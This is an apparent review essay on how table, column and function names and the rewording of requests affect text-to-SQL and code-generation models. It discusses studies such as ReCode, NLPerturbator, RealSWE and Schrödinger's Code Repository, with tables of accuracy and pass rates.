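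A list of **business terms and synonyms** records how people in an organisation talk about its data. The ferry company might record that "base" means `home_port` and that a "large ferry" carries more than 250 passengers. Gan and colleagues' synonym lists, a simple version of this, added 14 points on Spider-Syn when they contained the test's own synonyms, but lowered scores on other rewordings. The lists need continual upkeep because staff invent new terms and departments may use the same term differently.

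Such a layer can also contain *views*, which are saved queries that behave like tables. In *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design*, Zhang, Miao and Wang (2026) identified tables that past queries often combined and created views that joined them in advance. For example, a question about the elements in molecules with single bonds needs three tables from a chemistry database. A model that missed one of those tables could query a single view instead. Adding views changed accuracy by −0.1 to +2.8 points, depending on the system and benchmark.

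Renaming a database's tables and columns would break other software that uses it, so Zhang and colleagues put the new names in views and left the original tables unchanged. A language model proposed the names using the schema and past queries, which provided meanings that the old names did not contain. For example, it proposed `district_name` for a column called `A2`. The model also rewrote the past queries with the new names, and the researchers kept only the rewritten queries that returned the same results as the originals.

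The tests used versions of BIRD and Spider in which all the development databases formed one large schema. The prompts left out BIRD's column descriptions and hints. Half the questions served as past queries and the other half as the test set. The last column for each benchmark gives results for the renaming combined with the joined views and a step that shows the model only groups of tables that past queries had used together. The figures are execution accuracy in percent.

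| System and model | BIRD, original | BIRD, renamed | BIRD, all changes | Spider, original | Spider, renamed | Spider, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic system, GPT-4.1 mini | 49.8 | 50.5 | 52.3 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| Basic system, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.1 | 48.6 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Basic system, GPT-5.4 mini | 52.8 | 52.9 | 53.9 | 81.7 | 82.5 | 84.3 |
| DIN-SQL, GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
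| MAC-SQL, GPT-4.1 mini | 45.9 | 46.4 | 48.6 | 76.5 | 78.9 | 78.1 |
| CSCSQL, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 49.0 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 82.7 | 84.5 | 84.5 |

Renaming alone helped in all 12 comparisons, but only by 0.1 to 2.6 points. On BIRD's 767 test questions, a gain of 0.7 points is five more correct answers. The gains may have been small partly because most names in these benchmarks were already plain. But the gains from all three changes were not closely related to the quality of the names. A medical database with 77 percent of its column names in the Least grade gained nothing, while a student club database with only Regular names was among those that gained most.

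One of the paper's main examples also suggests that names can help in ways other than matching words. The question asks how many compounds are carcinogenic, and the column was originally called `label`. The model found this column but counted the rows marked "−" instead of those marked "+". After the column was renamed `carcinogenic_flag`, the model counted the correct rows because the new name made the meaning of "+" clear.

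Zhang and colleagues give two other cases as evidence that new names can mislead a model, but neither is convincing. One question is about the district with the second-highest number of crimes in 1995. The query they label correct ranks districts by the number of accounts dated 1995, while the one they label wrong ranks them by a column now called `crime_count_95`, which seems closer to the question. The other question is about a customer's nationality. The "correct" query returns the customer's segment, and the "wrong" one returns the country of the station that made the sale. Both cases look more like errors in the expected answers, which Jin and Zhu found throughout BIRD, than failures caused by renaming.

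The upkeep is mostly automatic, but each time the schema changes, someone has to update the views, the mapping between old and new names, and the rewritten past queries.

### Should the model infer the meaning, or should someone fix the database?

One view is that a good enough model should work out what a bad name means from its surroundings, as a new employee might. Kanchinadam and colleagues lean toward this view on layout, calling for systems that reason about the underlying concepts however the tables are arranged. Luoma and Kumar, like Zhang and colleagues, instead want to change the database, or at least the version of it that the model receives. In their view, an undocumented name may not contain the information the model needs.

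Several results suggest that models can infer what a name means without matching words. On NameGuess's data, GPT-4 recovered the exact original name in 69.3 percent of cases, against 43.4 percent for people. A program had created those abbreviations, partly at random, so they may have been unusually hard for people (one turned "medical" into "mmj"). But Columbo later reached about 90 percent on names that people had abbreviated. ADALab notes that newer and more capable models were less sensitive to bad names in the SNAILS tests. Renaming achieves little if a model can already interpret the name, and GPT-5.4 mini gained less than a point from it on either benchmark, though it gained nearly 3 points from joined views.

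The results for the most cryptic names support fixing the database, since these names made every model that Luoma and Kumar tested, including the best, worse at selecting columns. Automatic expansion cannot always recover what such a name means. Columbo requires an expansion to contain the letters of the abbreviation in order, so it could never discover that `c14` in KaggleDBQA means money under the No Child Left Behind Act. It also expanded only 62 percent of table names correctly in the environmental archive. In `2006_JD_SnowShrub`, for example, "JD" refers to the person who uploaded the data. Giving GPT-4o the correct column names barely helped, because none of them identified JD.

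In *Evidence-Guided Schema Normalization for Temporal Tabular Reasoning*, Thanga, Dixit and colleagues (2025) had language models turn Wikipedia's fact boxes into databases and then query them. They found that schema quality mattered more than model capability. Their best combination used Gemini 2.5 Flash to design the schema and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the queries. But they improved the structure and the treatment of dates along with the names, so their result does not show how much the names contributed.

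The two views are mostly right about different names. A model can be expected to understand `inv_hist`, and such names should continue to cause fewer errors as models improve. For `c14` or "JD", someone has to supply the meaning, or the model has to find it in documentation or past queries, because better reasoning cannot recover a fact that appears nowhere in the input or the training data. The models tested in SNAILS date from 2024 or earlier, so cryptic names could now cause fewer errors than Luoma and Kumar found.

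Even when a model can guess what a column name means, there is a case for having someone check the guess once and store it. If GPT-4o interprets `RUSS_CD` as "Russian code" while answering a question, the query may run without an error, and the user has little chance of noticing the mistake. Storing the name or description gives someone who knows the database a chance to correct it before anyone asks a question. But storing it also makes an unchecked mistake more damaging, because every later query will repeat it.

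## Rewording requests for general-purpose code, 2022 to 2026

A request for an ordinary program usually comes without a schema. In a typical test, a model receives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and it writes the rest:

```
def large_ferries(ferries, seats):
    """Return the names of the ferries that can
    carry more than the given number of people."""
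```

A model writing general-purpose code can choose its own names for most variables. It also uses names from the programming language and its libraries, such as `sorted`, but these are the same in every program, so they appear many times in its training data. A database column name such as `home_port`, however, may be new to it. If text-to-SQL systems fail on reworded questions mainly because they match words to unfamiliar names, rewording should do less harm in general-purpose code.

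Some words can still serve as cues. The function name `large_ferries` suggests the task even without a description, and the name of its parameter (input), `seats`, suggests what to compare. A model may also recognise the wording of a well-known exercise from its training data.

### Pass rates and worst-case pass rates

Researchers score generated programs with *unit tests*, each of which runs a function on a chosen input and checks the output. The *pass rate* is the share of tasks for which the generated code passes all its tests. As with execution accuracy, any program that produces the right results counts as correct.

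Average accuracy can stay steady even when many answers change, as with Picard in Dr.Spider. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) swapped easily confused words in multiple-choice questions, which changed about fifty answers per model but barely affected accuracy.

The *worst-case pass rate* counts a task as solved only if the model solves it in every one of several rewordings:

worst-case pass rate = (number of tasks solved in every rewording) / (number of tasks)

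Suppose a model attempts four tasks, each in its original wording and three others:

| Task | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Solved in every rewording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| B | pass | pass | fail | pass | no |
| C | pass | pass | pass | fail | no |
| D | fail | pass | fail | fail | no |

The pass rate is 75 percent on the original wording and 67 percent (8 of 12) on the rewordings. The worst-case pass rate is 25 percent. Adding rewordings can lower the worst-case rate but never raise it, so two worst-case rates are comparable only if they cover the same number of rewordings.

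Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, proposed this measure for generated code. They are a different team from those behind RAT-SQL and SAGE. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) uses the measure to study translation from C to Rust. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, instead estimated the smallest change to a description that would make a model's code wrong. They used this estimate to rank four older models, including Codex.

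### ReCode: descriptions, names and half-written code

Wang and colleagues altered tasks from two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They changed the descriptions in ten ways and the function names in six. In separate tests, they put the first half of a correct solution in the prompt and changed the syntax or layout of that code without changing what it did. They made five versions of each random change, such as typing errors, and one of each other change.

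The table gives results in percent for the strongest model tested, a 16-billion-parameter version of CodeGen. A task counts as solved only if the model solved it under every version of every change in that row.

| What changes | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, worst case | MBPP, original | MBPP, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 30.5 | 12.8 | 40.7 | 16.3 |
| Function name | 30.5 | 21.3 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
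| Syntax of the half-written code | 54.9 | 15.9 | 57.1 | 3.8 |
| Layout of the half-written code | 54.9 | 35.4 | 57.1 | 40.3 |

Changes to syntax did the most harm, and inserting code that never runs caused nearly all of it. On HumanEval, this change alone lowered the rate to 15.9 percent. In one example, the inserted code was a loop that runs zero times and contains the line `return ret`. The model wrote only a blank line after it, apparently because the function looked finished, a failure that has little to do with vocabulary.

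Changing names in the half-written code had a smaller effect. Replacing the most common variable name with `VAR_0` lowered the pass rate from 54.9 to 49.4 percent on HumanEval and from 57.1 to 51.3 percent on MBPP. These are ordinary pass rates because each result comes from a single version.

Replacing words in function names with synonyms did almost no damage. The model solved as many HumanEval tasks in all five versions as it had with the original names, and its rate on MBPP fell only from 40.7 to 38.4 percent. Randomly capitalizing letters in the function name did more harm on HumanEval, lowering the rate to 25.6 percent, even though the words stayed the same. Renaming a column does much more damage in text-to-SQL because the parser has to find that column, whereas here the model is not searching for the function and the description still explains the task.

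The changes to descriptions need a closer look, because the number of versions differs.

| Change to the description | Versions | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30.5 | 40.7 |
| Past tense | 1 | 30.5 | 40.2 |
| Translated into German and back | 1 | 24.4 | 38.7 |
| Synonyms | 5 | 20.1 | 23.3 |
| Wrong keys | 5 | 18.9 | 28.0 |
| Random capitals | 5 | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Extra or missing spaces | 5 | 17.7 | 28.7 |

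On MBPP, the relative loss was 43 percent with synonyms and 5 percent with translation, but these figures are not directly comparable because the model had to answer correctly with all five sets of synonyms and only one translation. If it had independently lost about 11 percent of its correct answers on each set of synonyms, the total loss would be the same 43 percent.

Many of the synonyms were also wrong. A program took them from WordNet, and in one description "string", the programming term for a piece of text, became "chain". Human judges rated a sample of altered prompts of all kinds, and for 90 percent of these, most judges agreed that the meaning was fully preserved. But to count as a success in the first row of the main table, a task must be solved from 38 altered descriptions. If one in ten descriptions was slightly off, at random, nearly every task would include at least one of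 them.

Typing errors can also end up in the program. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changes to individual words made performance on HumanEval collapse almost completely, because models copied the altered words into their code, which then failed to run. The T5 parser that invented a column called `cell_phone` made a similar mistake. Wang and colleagues limited this problem by leaving programming names unchanged when they altered descriptions.

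### Changes that programmers expect to see

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NLPerturbator*, tried to use only realistic changes to requests. They collected 25 kinds of change from earlier research and their own experience, then surveyed 52 people who had used language models to write code. For 18 of the 25, a majority said the change could occur in practice. Synonyms had the most support, at 96 percent, while most respondents rejected replacing letters with random characters. The survey recorded what respondents considered plausible and did not examine requests they had typed.

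A program applied the changes to HumanEval and to 427 MBPP tasks, and two of the researchers checked every result. They judged only 21 percent of its synonym substitutions to be natural on HumanEval, and 41 percent on MBPP. For example, the program had replaced "odd", as in odd numbers, with "queer". The researchers corrected the bad examples by hand before testing six open models with 6 to 15.5 billion parameters.

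The table gives average pass rates for the six models, in percent.

| Change to the description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 47.1 |
| Synonyms | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| Sentence rephrased | 30.0 | 46.4 |
| Wrong keys | 30.1 | 45.7 |
| Instruction turned into a question | 30.3 | 44.2 |
| Average of all changes | 30.9 | 46.2 |

(The paper prints much lower averages for synonyms, 18.3 and 27.7, but these do not match its own figures for the six models.)

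The average loss was about 1 percentage point. The paper's summary gives average losses of 4.8 to 6.1 percent, but these are relative losses for one change, turning the instruction into a question. The largest single loss, also relative, was 21.2 percent for the model InCoder, whose pass rate on those questions fell from 19.7 to 15.6 percent.

Rewording a request can reverse the answer even when the important words stay the same. In one task, the model WizardCoder had to write a function that finds whether a number is odd. When the request began with "Can you write" instead of "Write", its function swapped the results, returning true for even numbers. Word matching cannot explain this error, because both requests contained "odd".

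These losses are far smaller than those in *ReCode*, partly because each model had to succeed on only one version at a time and people had corrected the bad synonyms. *ReCode* also changed more of each description, replacing each eligible word with a probability of 35 percent.

The closest SQL measure is execution accuracy on a single rewording. On that measure, Codex lost 13.7 points in Dr.Spider when synonyms replaced references to columns, compared with less than 1 point for the synonyms here. The models and tasks differ, and Dr.Spider deliberately targeted the words that identify columns. Still, the difference is consistent with synonyms doing the most harm when a model must match a word to a particular identifier. Lu and colleagues found a 60-point fall for chart queries, but they used exact match, so their result is not comparable.

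### Wrong words or missing information?

Beginners often fail to get working code from language models. They may use the wrong technical terms or leave out information the model needs. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested these two explanations separately, using 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each completed one programming course. A student saw the first line of a function and a few tests, then wrote a description. Codex wrote the function from the description without seeing the tests. If the code failed, the student could revise the description and try again.

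To test the effect of word choice, two experts marked every reference to 12 programming concepts, such as lists and loops, in 953 prompts. The researchers then replaced the terms for one concept at a time with other terms students had used, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, wrote code from the prompts before and after each replacement.

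Replacing a student's loose term with the standard one did not reliably raise the pass rate. Some replacements lowered it, especially calling a list a "set" and replacing "return" with "print" or "display". In Python, a set is a different data type from a list, and a function that prints a value does not necessarily return it. These replacements therefore changed what the prompt asked for, much as replacing "dog" with "puppy" did in Spider-Syn.

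Experienced teachers listed the facts, or "clues", that a good description of each task should contain, so that the researchers could test the effect of missing information. One task was to add up a grocery bill with sales tax. A student described the prices, quantities and tax correctly, but the code failed some tests. It passed after the student added that the result should have no more than two decimal places.

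Students' final prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time when they contained every clue and 40 percent of the time when at least one was missing. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the teachers chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained. The 40 percent success rate contradicts the paper's statement that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail". In some of the exceptions, the function's name supplied the missing clue, and in others the student had written the expected answers into the prompt.

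Rewording sometimes helped too. Of the edits that led to success, 43 percent added no new clue. Most of those added detail to an existing clue, but 11 percent of all successful edits were trivial.

In one failure, the model matched the word "planet" too literally. A student wrote a complete description of a function that adds up the masses of the planets in a dictionary (a list of named entries) called `planets`. The model turned the condition "if the key is a planet" into a check that the entry was in `planets`, which is true of every entry.

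This study is the main challenge to explaining these failures by word matching alone, because changing the words had little effect unless it also changed the request. The result does not transfer directly to databases, because which words are synonyms varies from one database to another. But it does strengthen the suspicion that some reworded database questions, such as the one about the "distribution of countries", failed because the rewording dropped part of the request.

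*From Failing to Passing* (2026) cites a study by Larbi and colleagues in which ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete descriptions lowered pass rates by 20 to 40 percent. It also notes that the same kinds of change to a description can turn a wrong program into a correct one.

### Short requests to coding agents

By 2026, researchers were mostly testing agents, which can search a project's files, run its code and revise their work. A common benchmark, SWE-bench, gives an agent the code of an open-source project and a bug report or feature request. The agent succeeds if its code passes tests based on the project's real fix.

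*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88 percent of the real requests, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with minor details. Only 7 percent of the benchmark's reports were that sparse. The real requests were also much more casual.

The researchers rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble the real requests. All seven models they tested solved fewer of these than of the originals, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The best of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9 to 45.9 percent. The researchers did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.

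To find the cause, they changed the style and the information separately for four of the models:

- Casual wording with all the information kept changed the average success rate by 0.0 points on bug fixes and −1.8 on feature requests. No model's change was statistically significant.
- Removing minor details, the software environment and the steps to reproduce a bug cost 1.8 points in total.
- Removing the description of how the program should behave cost another 8.0 points on bug fixes, a significant loss for all four models.
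- Removing the reason for wanting a feature cost 3.4 points on feature requests.

This agrees with the study of beginners, and it is stronger evidence that missing information causes failures, because the researchers removed the information themselves. It also makes sense, since a developer who writes "this crashes on empty input, fix it" might want either an empty result or a clear error message, and the benchmark's tests may accept only one.

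The test of style provides less evidence about dependence on matching words, because the casual versions kept all file paths, error messages and pieces of code. An agent could still search the project for the exact names in the request.

### Renaming everything in a project

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *NLPerturbator*, also changed the names. It altered in four ways the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three versions of each task.

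| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Report reworded | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Project's own names replaced | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Functions listed in another order | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Relevant code rewritten | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

Rewording the report lowered scores by at most 2 points, even though it removed some identifiers not essential to the task. Replacing the names lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, the largest drop from any single change.

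This resembles renaming a database's columns, except that the researchers' program changed the names in the report as well as in the code. If `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite` in the project, it became `LedgerSuite` in the report too. An agent that relied on matching words between the two could have continued as before, so broken matches cannot explain most of the loss.

The agents may instead have remembered the original projects. In a separate check, the researchers showed models the reports a little at a time, without any code. On more than 65 percent of the tasks, each model gave details that were not in the prompt, such as the names of the affected files. On more than 18 percent of the tasks, the models recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests.

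The new names could also have made the tasks harder, since "ledger" is a poor name for something that handles queries. To test this, the researchers applied all four changes to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model's success rate was 17.27 percent with and without the changes, which suggests that memory caused the earlier loss. But the evidence is limited because 17.27 percent is only 19 tasks. If the model had lost the same proportion as on the older tasks, it would have solved four or five fewer.

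### Whether running the code recovers the losses

In both studies of agents, the models lost accuracy even though they could run the project's code and revise their work. Neither study tested the same models without that ability, so it is unclear how much larger the losses would have been.

With the short requests in *RealSWE*, six of the seven models took more steps than before, by 1.8 percent on average, but solved fewer tasks. Running a program can expose a crash or a misspelled name, but not which of two reasonable behaviours the user wanted, unless the project already has a test for it.

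Exploration seems to have helped more when the names changed. With all four changes in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, DeepSeek-v4-Flash took an average of 100 actions per task, up from 46, and lost 8 percent of its successes. GPT-5.4-mini took 20, up from 11, and lost 24 percent. More than 80 percent of the extra actions went into finding and understanding the relevant code, rather than editing or testing it. In one task from the web framework Django, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix. The two models differ in other ways, so the extra exploration may not explain DeepSeek's smaller loss.

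The beginners in Lucchetti and colleagues' study also revised after seeing failed tests. Those who looped back to a result they had already seen eventually succeeded 30 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the others. Of the 44 attempts that escaped such a loop, 33 escaped after the student added a clue or more detail. Kim and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could ask for missing information before it starts work, much as PRECISE asked users to reword questions it could not interpret.
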